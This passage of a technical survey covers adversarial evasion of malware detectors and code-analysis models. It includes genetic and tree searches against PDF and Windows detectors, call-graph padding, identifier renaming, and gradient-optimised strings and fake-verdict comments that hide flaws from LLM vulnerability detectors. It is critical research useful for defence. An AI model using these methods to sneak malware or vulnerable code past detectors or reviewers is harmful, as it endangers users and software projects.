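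EvadeML, which Xu and others published in 2016, works without access to the detector's weights. It attacked two PDF detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, which were designed in 2012 and 2013. PDFrate is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it uses metadata and structural features. Hidost is a support vector machine that uses the document's hierarchy of objects.

EvadeML's genetic search starts with copies of a malicious PDF and randomly adds or removes elements in each copy's object tree. It then further mutates the variants that the detector scores as least malicious and that still show the malicious network activity in a sandbox. Unlike the Android attack, which avoids deletions, EvadeML can delete parts of the file because the sandbox reveals when a deletion has disabled the malware.

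This test checks the malicious behaviour itself, so it is stronger than starting an app on an emulator. However, the search keeps any variant that passes, so a document can lose behaviour that the sandbox doesn't test for. That may not matter to an attacker who needs only the network connection, but it would matter for malware that does several things or waits before doing them.

As Pierazzi and colleagues note, the evasive PDFs also showed that the presence of font objects had a large effect on the detectors' verdicts, although fonts have nothing to do with whether a document is malicious. An attacker can easily add a font, but a defender can just as easily stop using that feature, so an attack shouldn't rely on something so fragile.

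HideNoSeek, an attack by Fass and others (2019), hides malicious scripts without random mutation. It looks for parts of a benign JavaScript program whose syntax tree matches the malicious one, and transplants code between them so that the result has the structure of the benign program. The result keeps the malicious behaviour by construction, but it can still look odd to an analyst if the malware relies on obsolete components that a modern benign script would not use.

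### Unused bytes and working instructions in Windows files

A Windows executable starts with headers that describe how to load the rest of the file. Windows ignores some header fields, the padding between sections, and any data after the last section, known as the overlay. An attacker can change this space without understanding the program's instructions. *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and others, 2021) searches for such edits with the genetic algorithm described in the previous section, which fills the space with content from benign files.

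*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such attacks work only on detectors that read raw bytes, such as MalConv (2018). A control-flow graph has no node for padding, so adding padding would not affect a detector that reads only the graph. But the claim is too strong, because some of the edits also change the header and section metadata that other detectors use. Preprocessing that removes unused bytes would undo many of these edits. Some programs keep data in the overlay, so the defender has to preprocess a copy of the file, not the program that the user runs.

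In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and others (2021) rewrite a malicious program's instructions using binary diversification, which produces copies of a program that have different instructions but should behave the same. One such technique moves instructions to another part of the file and puts a jump in their place. Koo and Polychronakis proposed this technique in 2016 as a defence against attackers who reuse fragments of a program's own code. The white-box form of the attack uses the model's gradient to guide its choice of rewrites.

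A defender can't undo these changes by deleting code. For example, an attacker could replace line 4 of the toy program, `total = n * 2`, with `total = n + n`. Deleting the new line would break the program. To cancel the change, a defender would have to convert both versions to the same standard form before classifying them. An optimiser can do this for simple patterns, but no tool can do it for every pair of equivalent programs, because program equivalence is undecidable.

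Rewriting working instructions also makes it easier to damage the program. Ling and colleagues ran the 2021 attack against three detectors, with limits of 200 iterations and 5% growth in file size. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, 12% to 16% of the malware detected before the attack evaded detection after it. Only 39% to 42% of the evasive files sampled passed a sandbox test of their behaviour. Ling and colleagues were presenting a competing attack, and their limits may have held the older one back. Still, the results show that a tool designed to preserve behaviour can fail to do so in most of the evasive files tested.

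### Splitting the control-flow graph

Some newer detectors represent a program as a graph. A graph neural network gives each node a vector, repeatedly mixes it with the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and then combines all the vectors into one, which it scores. Magic (2019) applies such a network to the control-flow graph. MalGraph (2022) uses both the control-flow graph of each function and the call graph between functions.

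Ling and colleagues designed the MalGuise attack to change the nodes and arrows of the control-flow graph together. It selects an instruction that calls a function and moves it to another place in the file. One jump takes the program there, and another brings it back after the call. This splits one block of the graph into three. MalGuise also adds instructions that cancel each other out, such as adding 1 to a number and then subtracting it. The program still makes the same calls in the same order.

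Ling and colleagues tested MalGuise on 10,000 malicious Windows files, using detectors trained on a collection of about 210,000 files. At a 1% false-positive rate, MalGuise evaded MalGraph (2022) with 97.5% of the files that detector had originally caught, Magic (2019) with 99.3%, and MalConv (2018) with 34.4%. They then identified which added instructions had worked best and restricted the attack to the 25 most frequent types, which raised the rate against MalConv to 97.8%. An attacker would need a similar round of trial attacks to learn which instructions to use, so 34.4% is a better estimate for a first attempt.

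When the attack used only the detour or only the added instructions, fewer than 5% of files evaded MalGraph and Magic, compared with more than 97% when it used both. With both changes, modifying one block was enough for 61% of the files that evaded Magic, and more than 98% of all evasive files had at most four modified blocks.

Ordinary obfuscation was much less effective. Ling and colleagues ran the malware through three commercial or open-source tools that compress or disguise executables. At a 1% false-positive rate, no tool got more than 3.3% of the files past any detector. These tools change much of the program, but they don't select changes that would make the model classify it as benign.

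### Adding functions to the call graph

MalGuise splits existing functions but adds no new ones, so it leaves the call graph nearly unchanged. *PhantomCall* (2026) adds functions. Like MalGuise, the attack reroutes a call through new code, which first makes the original call. The new code then calls dummy functions that do nothing of consequence, and returns to where the program left off. Unlike the transplanted code in the Android attack, the dummy functions run, so dead-code removal can't remove them as unreachable.

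The experiment used malware that people submitted to a public collection in 2025. The targets were MalConv (2018), MalGraph (2022) and SAFE+GNN, a design from 2023 that reads only the call graph. The researchers trained SAFE+GNN on files from 2024, and it reached 95% accuracy on its test set. The success rates at a 1% false-positive rate were:

| Detector | MalGuise | PhantomCall |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv (2018) | 97.1% | 98.3% |
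| MalGraph (2022) | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| SAFE+GNN (2023 design, 2024 training data) | 0.9% | 85.0% |

The last row shows how much an attack depends on the detector's input. PhantomCall's success against SAFE+GNN fell from 85% to 0.1% when it rerouted calls without adding the dummy functions.

SAFE+GNN summarises a program by averaging the vectors of all its functions. If a program has $n$ functions with the average vector $\bar{h}$, and the attacker adds $m$ functions with the average vector $\bar{d}$, the summary becomes roughly

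$$\frac{n\bar{h} + m\bar{d}}{n + m}$$

In a program with 1,000 functions, three dummy functions make up 0.3% of the average, but 3,000 make up 75%. Success rates on a subset of 209 files follow this pattern, rising from 3.8% when the attack added one to three functions at each rerouted call to 84.2% when it added around 3,000. The additions also made the files larger, by a median of 16.5% in the main experiment. For MalConv and MalGraph, one to three functions per call were enough, and the median growth was below 0.5%.

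These rates also cover only a selected set of files. The researchers removed packed files, which hide their code by compressing or encrypting it, and files without a suitable call to reroute. They set size limits and, as usual, started only from detected malware. The 100% success rate against MalConv at a 0.1% false-positive rate is therefore based on 559 files, compared with 3,662 at 1%. At the stricter setting, MalConv missed most of the malware it detected at the looser one, even before anyone modified the files.

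### Testing behaviour in a sandbox

Ling and colleagues tested whether MalGuise's files still behaved like the originals by recording the sequence of Windows system functions that each called in a sandbox. They compared two sequences $a$ and $b$ by their edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence:

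$$d(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{edit}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Requiring a distance of 0 would be too strict, because malware often acts randomly and can produce a different sequence each time it runs. The researchers therefore ran every original file twice and measured the distance between the two runs. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of these distances. A modified file passed if its distance from the original was below that threshold.

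Between 91.7% and 93.5% of the evasive MalGuise files passed, depending on the detector and threshold. *PhantomCall* reports 86% to 97% on nearly the same test. Its version excluded originals that made fewer than 20 calls in either run, because a few differences in such a short sequence produce a large distance.

The test is much stronger than checking that a file starts, but it applies a single threshold to all the files in a group, and the most erratic malware largely determines that threshold. If a few originals vary a lot between runs, a normally consistent program could lose part of its behaviour and still pass. The sandbox also misses functions that neither version uses during the run.

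An attacker needs a file that both evades detection and works, so we should multiply the evasion rate by the pass rate. When MalGuise attacks MalGraph (2022), 97.5% of files evade detection and 91.8% of those pass the test, so about 90% do both. The product is about 82% for PhantomCall against SAFE+GNN, but only 6.5% for the 2021 instruction-rewriting attack against MalGraph, which has an evasion rate of 15.6% and a pass rate of 41.8%.

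Many of the failures occur because PhantomCall inserts a new section before the file's overlay, which moves the overlay. Malware sometimes stores an encrypted payload there and reads it from a fixed position in its own file, so after the move it reads the wrong bytes. In the attacks against MalConv and MalGraph, 54 files produced a full sequence of calls that differed too much from the original, and 52 of these had an overlay. The inserted instructions were harmless by design, but the attack relies on the false assumption that nothing in the rest of the file depends on its position.

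### Traces that a defender can look for

The added code also has to survive preprocessing. Ling and colleagues ran a code optimiser over the modified files before classifying them. The optimiser was not tailored to the attack, but it undid some of the changes by removing dead code and simplifying the control-flow graph. MalGuise's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.3% against MalGraph, from 99.3% to 93.9% against Magic, and from 97.8% to 74.6% against MalConv.

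They then wrote rules for a defender who knows how MalGuise works. One rule looks for executable code outside the file's main code section. The other looks for the detour, in which do-nothing instructions separate a call from a jump. The detour rule caught 97% of the modified files but also flagged 52% of benign ones. Requiring both signs reduced false alarms to 3% and detections to 68%. Even a 3% false alarm rate makes a rule hard to use when most files are benign.

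For PhantomCall, the rules worked better than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives false-positive rates of 9.5% to 17.4% for rules that catch every modified file. Another rule flags programs with extra executable sections in which no function calls another. It caught 99.9% of the files modified by the default version of the attack and flagged only 0.1% of 6,867 benign programs.

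The attacker can reduce this rule's detection rate to 10.5% by making the dummy functions call each other. But this change also makes the attack less successful. At a 1% false-positive rate, its success rate falls from 94% to 89% against MalGraph, in the version that uses a more cautious search, and from 85% to 51% against SAFE+GNN. A defender who combines the rule with a call-graph detector can force the attacker to choose between leaving an obvious trace and failing much more often.

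### Information and queries

The attacks need different information from the detector, and they spend it differently:

| Attack | Knowledge or feedback | Search | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android transplantation | full model | greedy choice from prepared code | usually under 100 seconds to insert the code |
| EvadeML | score, plus a sandbox | genetic programming | a detector query and a sandbox run for the variants |
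| MalGuise | verdict, or score if available | Monte Carlo tree search | at most 240 search rounds by default |
| PhantomCall | score | greedy search or simulated annealing | 5 to 245 evasive files an hour at a 1% false-positive rate |

An attacker who has the full model can search offline without querying the detector. MalGuise has to query the detector, but it limits the number of queries by considering up to six edits and running 40 rounds of search for each. With 20 rounds per edit, its success rate already exceeded 97%. When the detector returned only a verdict and no score, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 96.8% against MalGraph and stayed at 99.3% against Magic, so hiding the score would not have protected either detector. This is probably because one or two edits are so often enough that the attacker doesn't need a score to guide a long series of them.

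PhantomCall's greedy search keeps an edit only if it lowers the score. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts an edit that raises the score, so it can escape from a point where every small change does so. It accepts an increase of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and usually lowers the temperature $T$ as the search continues. Annealing found more files that evaded detection with only one rerouted call, but greedy search succeeded more often against SAFE+GNN (85% versus 64.5%). Annealing mostly compared do-nothing instructions, which hardly affect that detector. Search still matters against the other detectors. When the attack chose instructions at random and tried each site once, its success against MalGraph fell from 94% to 42%.

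The speeds in the table overstate how fast an attacker could produce evasive files, because they exclude the time spent on files that never evaded detection. MalGuise, for instance, has a speed of 7 files an hour against SAFE+GNN, although it succeeded with fewer than 1 file in 100.

Reinforcement learning is meant to apply experience from one file to the next, but the early agent in the previous section needed thousands of queries. *MAB-Malware* (Song and others, 2022) simplifies the problem by treating it as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each type of edit corresponds to a machine. The algorithm divides its attempts between edits that have often worked and edits it has rarely tried, and it needs only the detector's verdicts. It has less to learn because it ignores how the best edit depends on the edits already made. This simplification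 is reasonable when edits act independently, but less so when they share side effects.

SRL, another reinforcement-learning attack from 2022, inserts do-nothing instructions into a control-flow graph. It outputs a modified graph but no program, so its success rate is at best an upper estimate. The rate also depends on who runs the attack. At a 1% false-positive rate, Ling and colleagues measured 2.4% against MalGraph. *PhantomCall* reports 30.1% against the same detector, but it used a reimplementation of SRL with different limits and newer malware. Comparisons with a rival attack are therefore weak evidence unless the rival's developers helped set it up.

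### Commercial antivirus products

Ling and colleagues also ran MalGuise against five antivirus products, using 1,000 malware samples. The success rate was 11.3% for Kaspersky, 31.9% for ClamAV, 36.0% for Comodo, 48.8% for McAfee and 70.6% for Microsoft Defender ATP. Restricting the attack to the most successful instructions raised the highest rate to 75.0%. Except for Microsoft's product, the rates are far below those against the research detectors. This may be because commercial products combine a learned model with signatures and other checks, and an edit that changes the graph leaves most signatures intact.

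In April 2026, the researchers behind PhantomCall scanned 5,029 modified files from each of the two attacks with four antivirus engines:

| Engine (April 2026) | PhantomCall | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Norton | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| Microsoft Defender | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| ClamAV | 74.3% | 74.8% |

PhantomCall's advantage over MalGuise disappears against these engines. That advantage came from changing the call graph, which these engines may not rely on. Both attacks leave the original malicious code and data in the file, where signatures can still match them. ClamAV's nearly identical rates for the two attacks suggest that its result depends more on the engine than on either method. For instance, if ClamAV recognises some malware by a fingerprint of the whole file, any change to the file would evade that check.

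The two sets of results don't show that Microsoft's protection improved between 2024 and 2026, because the studies used different malware and different Microsoft products. The 2026 test of Defender also used only its local signatures and heuristics. Scanning stored files doesn't test protection that acts when a program runs, so such results are limited evidence about deployed systems.

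## Experiments on models that read source code

Compilation discards much of what programmers write for other people, including comments, layout and often the names of variables. A model that reads source code receives this text, so an attacker can change the model's input without changing the compiled program. The attacker can also add unused code, or replace a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. These edits are less likely to break the program than rewriting an executable. Renaming a local variable, for example, does not move any data the program relies on, whereas PhantomCall broke some Windows malware by moving data that the program expected at a fixed position.

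The edited source must still compile, and a single stray quotation mark can prevent that. It should also look as if a person wrote it, because developers read each other's source code, whereas hardly anyone reads an executable's instructions before running it. Someone who hides a security flaw in a shared project has to get it past both the other developers and the model.

### Imitating another programmer

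A model can learn to identify who wrote a program from the programmer's habits, such as preferring one kind of loop. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) attacks two such models. The first, by Caliskan and others, is a random forest that uses the words in the code and its abstract syntax tree, which represents how statements and expressions nest. The second, by Abuhamad and others, is a neural network that uses only the words.

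Quiring and colleagues rebuilt both models and trained them on C++ programs that 204 people had submitted to the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. All 204 had solved the same eight problems, so the models couldn't distinguish them by subject matter. On a problem absent from the training data, the models identified the right author 90.4% and 88.4% of the time.

The attack uses 36 transformations built on Clang, a compiler front end. Some replace one kind of loop with another or move a block of code into its own function. Others change a variable's type or name, or the library functions that the program uses. Even a small change can require analyzing the surrounding program. To replace the C++ output stream `cout` with the older function `printf`, the tool needs the type of each printed value and the number of decimal places. It gets the types from the syntax tree and follows the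 control-flow graph to find the last statement that set the precision.

The attacker can submit code to the model and see a score for every author, but knows nothing else about the model. A single transformation often leaves the scores unchanged, so a search that accepts only immediate improvements gets stuck. Quiring and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a game in which each transformation is a move, and use Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also uses. Starting from the current version of the code, the search picks a branch that has scored well or has rarely been tried. It then generates sequences of up to five further transformations, submits the resulting files to the model, and records their scores for every transformation on the path to them. After a set number of rounds, it applies the first transformation with the best average score and repeats the process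 from the new version. Because this average includes the scores of later versions, the search can choose a transformation that has no effect by itself but leads to useful ones.

The attack succeeded on more than 99% of the files that the models had attributed correctly, which cut their accuracy to about 1%. Most successful attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that originally averaged 74 lines. The random forest shows an extreme case of side-effect features, since most of these small edits still altered around half of its features. This happens because the model's weighting scheme spreads a change in one word over many features.

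Impersonating a particular person was harder. Quiring and colleagues took 20 of the programmers and tried to make each one's code look like that of each of the others. When they had two of the target's files to copy names and habits from, they succeeded in 77% of attempts against the random forest and 81% against the neural network. Without those files, the rates were 71% and 69%. In a separate test on the random forest, an attacker who practised on a substitute model and never queried the real one succeeded 52% of the time. A malware author could use such an attack to incriminate someone else, so even the lowest of these rates would be a serious problem if a court or an employer relied on the model.

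### Did the rewritten code pass as genuine?

Every modified program gave the same output as the original on the contest's test file. This is a stronger test than checking that the code compiles, but it can still miss serious damage. For example, one transformation replaces a C++ string, which can grow to any length, with an array of 1,000 characters. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't strictly equivalent. The test passes if the contest input fits into the array, but a longer input could cause a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw.

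To test plausibility, they recruited five professional computer scientists and ten students. Each participant received three unmodified files for reference and six files to judge, knowing that the attack had modified three of the six. The participants judged 60% of the files correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some mistook unused type definitions or inconsistent operators in the original code for signs of tampering.

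The study produced only 90 judgements, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Odd edits are also easier to hide in contest code, because people write it in a hurry and nobody has to maintain it. The participants saw each file without its earlier version, whereas a reviewer on a software project usually sees which lines have changed and might ask why someone had replaced a working `for` loop.

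### Choosing names with a gradient

Quiring and colleagues had to discover useful edits by trial. An attacker with access to the model's gradient can select a new name more directly, as Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, showed. Their main target was code2vec, a neural network that reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name from about 200,000 possibilities. It gives the name `sort`, with 98.5% confidence, to a method that puts an array of numbers in order. In outline, with comments in place of the loops and the swap, the method looks like this:

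```java
void f(int[] array) {
  // go through all neighbouring pairs until none is out of order
  if (array[j] > array[j+1]) {
    // swap the two numbers
  }
}
```

The attack changes one name wherever it occurs:

```java
void f(int[] ttypes) {
  // go through all neighbouring pairs until none is out of order
  if (ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1]) {
    // swap the two numbers
  }
}
```

The method still sorts, but code2vec now predicts `contains` with 99.97% confidence. If the attacker leaves `array` unchanged and adds an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, the prediction becomes `escape`.

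The network first converts each name $w$ into a list of numbers, its embedding $e_w$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's error on the attacker's chosen label with respect to the embedding of the current name $v$. Replacing $v$ with $w$ then changes the error by roughly

$$(e_w - e_v) \cdot g$$

Yefet and colleagues represent a name as a vector with a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. A single gradient with respect to this vector estimates the effect of switching to each name, and the attacker wants the name with the most negative estimate. The estimates hold for small changes, but swapping one name for another is a large change, so the attack runs the model on the best candidates. If none of them works, it repeats the calculation from the new name.

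In untargeted attacks, where any wrong prediction counts as a success, renaming one variable with the help of the gradient succeeded on 94% of the methods that code2vec had named correctly. Adding an unused variable with a name chosen the same way succeeded on 78%. With the same number of tries, random names succeeded on 66% when renaming a variable and 45% when adding one. The gradient clearly helps, but the model depends so heavily on names that an attacker can often succeed without it.

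Renaming variables forced the model to predict a chosen label about 39% of the time, averaged over ten target labels. This is far below the abstract's "up to 89%", which is the rate for the easiest label, `mergeFrom`. For four of the ten labels, using a simple count to find the variable name most typical of the target label in the training data worked better than using the gradient to choose a name.

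Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks that fill in a missing variable by choosing from a few candidates of the right type. Renaming an unrelated variable made one network choose wrongly in 42% of cases and the other in 16%. A developer who accepted the wrong suggestion would have code that compiles but contains a bug. The attacks rarely worked on other programs, and there was no significant evidence that they carried over between models.

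The unused variable is easy to detect because an ordinary compiler can warn about it. Yefet and colleagues correctly argue that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general, but finding an unused variable does not require solving that problem. The Android attack used opaque predicates designed to prevent such easy detection.

### Hiding a flaw from a language model

Some software projects now use a language model to check new code for security flaws before accepting it. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) studies an attacker who wants to get code that such a model has flagged accepted without fixing the flaw.

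They adapted a method that others had developed to make chatbots ignore their safety training. It uses the gradient to improve a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads) one position at a time. For a string $\sigma$ and a vulnerable function $x$, the attacker maximises

$$\log p(\text{benign} \mid T(x,\sigma)) - \log p(\text{vulnerable} \mid T(x,\sigma))$$

where $T$ inserts the string into the code. Sun and colleagues average this difference over ten vulnerable functions, so that one string works on many programs and the attacker needn't start again for each.

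The gradient contains no information about C's grammar, so the best string by this measure might include an unmatched bracket or misplaced quotation mark that would stop the code from compiling. Sun and colleagues therefore limit both the characters in the string and where it can go. It can replace a variable's name if it contains only letters, digits and underscores. It can also go into a comment, an unused macro, a block that the compiler skips, or a branch whose condition is always false.

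They optimised the strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, and then used them unchanged against six others. The table gives the share of detected flaws that at least one of the five kinds of edit hid, and the share of functions that each model flagged before the attack, out of 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 500 harmless ones.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Detections lost to at least one edit |
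|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 99.7% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | not given | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 44.0% |

The attack works on GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which are proprietary, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent it. But the figures in the last column are for an attacker who can try all five edits and find out which one worked. The best single edit hid 71.6% of the flaws that GPT-4o had detected and 28.1% of those that GPT-5-mini had detected. Strings optimised on a larger open model raised the renaming attack's success rate on GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

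Access to the target's own gradient sometimes made the attack worse. Against CodeAstra, it raised the success rate of renaming from 4.7% to 85.4% but lowered the success rate of placing text in a skipped block from 42.6% to 16.6%. An attacker with access to the model could always use the transferred string instead, so the 16.6% must come from a poor search and doesn't show that CodeAstra resists this edit.

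The evidence that the edits are harmless varies. Neither a comment nor code in a branch that never runs can change what a C program does, provided the code compiles. Sun and colleagues ran the compiler's syntax check on 1,434 of the functions after each edit. All of them passed with the comments, macros, skipped blocks and dead branches, and 90.9% passed with the renaming. The rest failed because new names collided with names in the standard headers, and the researchers counted these cases as failed attacks.

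The renaming needs a stricter test. The main text describes replacing a variable's name within its scope, but the appendix gives a simple string replacement. Taken literally, this would turn `strlen` into a function that doesn't exist whenever the attacker renamed a variable called `len`. The compiler check ran with the warning for undeclared functions off, so it could have missed the error. Nobody ran the programs, since most of the collection is single functions without the projects they came from.

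Sun and colleagues did not test whether people found the altered code plausible. They concede that the optimised names often look unnatural and that a style checker might flag them. A reviewer would probably notice these names, whereas the developers in the authorship study found that study's changes hard to spot.

### Names and comments that mislead

Optimised strings are mostly gibberish, so they exploit the model differently from a lie that a person could understand. In *SoK*, a systematization of research on the security of AI tools for code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested edits with a readable meaning. They compared Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3 with UniXcoder, an older, smaller transformer that they fine-tuned on BigVul, a collection of vulnerable and harmless functions.

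Two of the six edits rename a function so that its name contains "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable". Another adds a step that appears to clean the input but leaves the flaw in place. The other three give variables alarming names, use a notoriously dangerous function safely, or define a macro that gives a dangerous function the name of a safe one. The edits are meant to preserve whether a function is vulnerable, but not necessarily the rest of its behaviour. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to keep a flaw.

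Renaming functions and adding a useless cleaning step lowered accuracy for both kinds of model. In most cases the errors matched what the edit suggested, with exceptions for GPT-4o and UniXcoder on one of the two function names. The cleaning step was tested on the fewest functions, only 28. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent, because it describes one edit as giving a safe function the name "vulnerable" but lists only vulnerable functions as samples for that edit.

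Alarming variable names and the disguised macro mostly had no effect. The safe use of a dangerous function made Qwen3, Claude and Gemini more likely to answer "vulnerable" and the other models more likely to answer "non-vulnerable". Measuring only the fall in accuracy would have hidden this difference, which matters because an attacker gains nothing from an edit that makes the detector more likely to flag the code.

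Averaged over the attacks, accuracy fell by 4.4% for GPT-4o, 6.1% for UniXcoder, and between 13% and 19% for the other models, with Gemini's falling the most. GPT-4o's small average drop is partly an artefact of averaging, because gains under some edits cancel losses under others. On C++ code, its accuracy rose by an average of 6.7% under four of the edits. Wu and colleagues attribute this rise to GPT-4o's low accuracy before one of the function-name edits.

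Comments need separate consideration because a security reviewer might reasonably expect them to be informative. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, an optimised string in a comment hid 65.5% of the flaws that GPT-4o had detected and 18.3% of those detected by GPT-5-mini. The surrounding comment also described the function as "verified", but that word is unlikely to explain the effect, because random tokens in a comment hid only 13.2% of the detected flaws, compared with 91.5% for the optimised string under the same conditions. The experiments included no such control for the macro, the skipped block or the dead branch, where the fixed text contains words such as "safe" or "benign".

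A cruder comment, which imitated the format of the detector's answer and gave the verdict as benign, hid between 55% and 99% of detected flaws, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness because the comment exploits the model's answer format rather than its reading of the code. The comment resembles an instruction addressed to the model, and some real malware also contains such instructions.

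Neither study tested a false claim in ordinary English, such as a comment saying that the caller has already checked the length of the input. Any reviewer who sees only one function would find it hard to tell whether such a comment is true, because the caller's code is elsewhere in the project.

The newest model in these two studies is the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. Neither study covers a model released in 2026, or a detector that can search the rest of the project and run the code. Their success rates may not apply to such systems, which could check a claim that GPT-4o had to accept or reject without checking.

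### Was the detector guessing?

An attack on a model is meaningful only if the model did better than chance before the attack. The authorship attribution models clearly did, because they identified the right programmer among 204 about 90% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time. So did code2vec, which chooses among 200,000 possible names. A vulnerability detector has only two possible answers, so one that flags most code will catch most vulnerable code even if it can't distinguish it from safe code.

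CodeAstra flagged 69.1% of vulnerable functions and 70.0% of harmless ones, so it had no measurable ability to tell them apart. The attack removed 95% of its "detections", which shows that an attacker can change the model's answer but is little evidence that the attack hid flaws from it. StarCoder2 flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions, but without a false-alarm rate we can't tell whether it flags nearly every function.

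For the other models, the two columns give a rough estimate of how many genuine detections, meaning those that depended on the flaw, the attacks removed. Suppose GPT-4o would have flagged 36.2% of the vulnerable functions even without their flaws, as it did with the harmless ones. The remaining 9.8 percentage points are then genuine detections. After the attacks, GPT-4o still detected 6.0% of the vulnerable functions. Even if all of those detections were genuine, the edits removed at least 3.8 of the 9.8 points. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 kept almost no detections, so they must have lost nearly all of their genuine ones. GPT-5-mini had about 19 points of genuine detections, but it still flagged 41% of the vulnerable functions afterwards, so the attack may have removed only detections that did not depend on the flaw.

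GPT-5-mini's 44% is also hard to interpret because its interface doesn't let users turn off the randomness in its answers. If the model had a 10% chance of changing from "vulnerable" to "benign" each time it read the same function, five readings would produce at least one change in 41% of cases, even without an attack. Readers would need to know how often its answer changes on unmodified code. Randomness matters less for GPT-4o, which Sun and colleagues ran at the least random setting. A more random setting changed the overall success rate by less than two percentage points.

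As another control, Sun and colleagues report that every harmless function a model had labelled benign stayed benign after the edits. They take this as evidence that the attack specifically hides vulnerabilities. But the strings were optimised to produce the answer "benign", so the same result would be expected if they worked on any code. Attacking harmless functions that the models had wrongly flagged would be more informative. If the edits cleared those as often as they cleared vulnerable ones, they would be reducing the model's general tendency to flag code, not specifically hiding the flaw.

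The comparison by Wu and colleagues has a similar weakness. The language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 on F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. If F1 refers to the vulnerable class, as it usually does, a detector that flagged every function in their balanced sample would score 0.67. UniXcoder scored 0.85, so its errors after the edits are better evidence that misleading names can hide a flaw from a working detector. That score may be inflated, though, because UniXcoder was trained on BigVul, which Sun and colleagues note has wrong labels and overlap between training and test data.

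A stronger test would use pairs of functions that differ only in the flaw. BigVul contains both the vulnerable and repaired versions of many functions, and Wu and colleagues used such pairs in a different experiment. An attack study could start with the pairs in which the detector flags only the vulnerable version, then count how many of these detections the attack's edits remove.

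## Re-running the attacks: do the altered programs still work?

Researchers who design an attack usually also choose the test of whether the modified programs still work, and most have chosen an easy one. In *DroidBreaker*, a June 2026 paper, Christian Scano and colleagues applied a harder test to apps modified by three earlier Android attacks. Many of the apps crashed or behaved differently from the originals, and some failed to install. The paper also proposes a new attack of the same name.

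### Five levels of testing

A modified app can fail at several stages, so a test that stops early misses the later failures. The levels are:

1. The app builds, meaning that the tools can pack the altered parts into an installable file.
2. It installs, although none of its code has run yet.
3. It starts. Android now loads the app's classes, and its verifier rejects any that contain invalid bytecode.
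4. It runs for a few minutes without a fatal entry in the phone's log, while a tool presses buttons and opens screens.
5. It makes the same monitored calls, meaning that every sensitive system function that the original called also appears in the record of the modified app.

Scano and colleagues call the first two levels a "smoke test". Of the ten earlier Android attacks they reviewed, two were tested only at the first level. For others, researchers started the apps or looked for particular log messages, often by hand and on a few samples. None of the evaluations compared the calls made by the original and modified apps. The survey *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (2022) had already included how an attack assesses functionality as a category in its taxonomy.

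The fifth level needs the most equipment. Scano and colleagues ran the apps on a real phone, because some malware stays quiet when it detects an emulator. They first listed the system functions that the original app could call, keeping those related to matters such as storage, networking and communication between components. They then monitored the same functions in both versions. If $C(z)$ is the set of monitored functions that app $z$ calls during its run, the modified app $z'$ has to satisfy

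$$C(z) \subseteq C(z')$$

It also fails if it crashes, or if code that should never run leaves a message in the log.

### Two repairs to the transplantation attack

The best-known attack in the re-run, by Pierazzi and colleagues, transplants benign code into malware. Scano and colleagues ran it on 100 malicious apps from 2018. It built altered versions of only four apps when the target was DREBIN and none when it was Sec-SVM, and those four didn't run. In the original experiment, 89.5% of transplantations against DREBIN had finished without errors.

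Such a large gap suggests the attack depends heavily on its software environment. Scano and colleagues contacted the original researchers and tried several combinations of tool versions, but the best one still produced only four apps. The attack is therefore hard to reproduce, though the earlier figures may still be correct.

They traced the build failures to the opaque predicate, the always-false condition that keeps the transplanted code from running. It compiled into a form in which FlowDroid, the transplantation software, could find no valid place to insert code. A small change to the condition fixed this, and all 100 apps then built and installed. But none of the 50 they then tested would run. FlowDroid had added placeholder copies of Android's own classes and marked some of them with a flag that is invalid for a class, so the verifier rejected them at startup.

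These apps would have received a perfect score in a study that stopped at the second level. Pierazzi and colleagues had tested one level further and reported that their apps started on an emulator. Perhaps their version of Android accepted the flag, or their tools never produced it.

After the second repair removed the unnecessary classes, all 50 apps ran without a fatal error. It is unclear how many made the same calls as the originals, because the paper's table gives 32 and its text gives 38. Scano and colleagues suggest that the opaque predicates changed the execution path, so some of the original calls no longer happened. They give no example, and it is hard to see how this would work, because the predicate decides only whether the transplanted code runs and the rest of the app should continue as before.

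### Broken tools and flawed ideas

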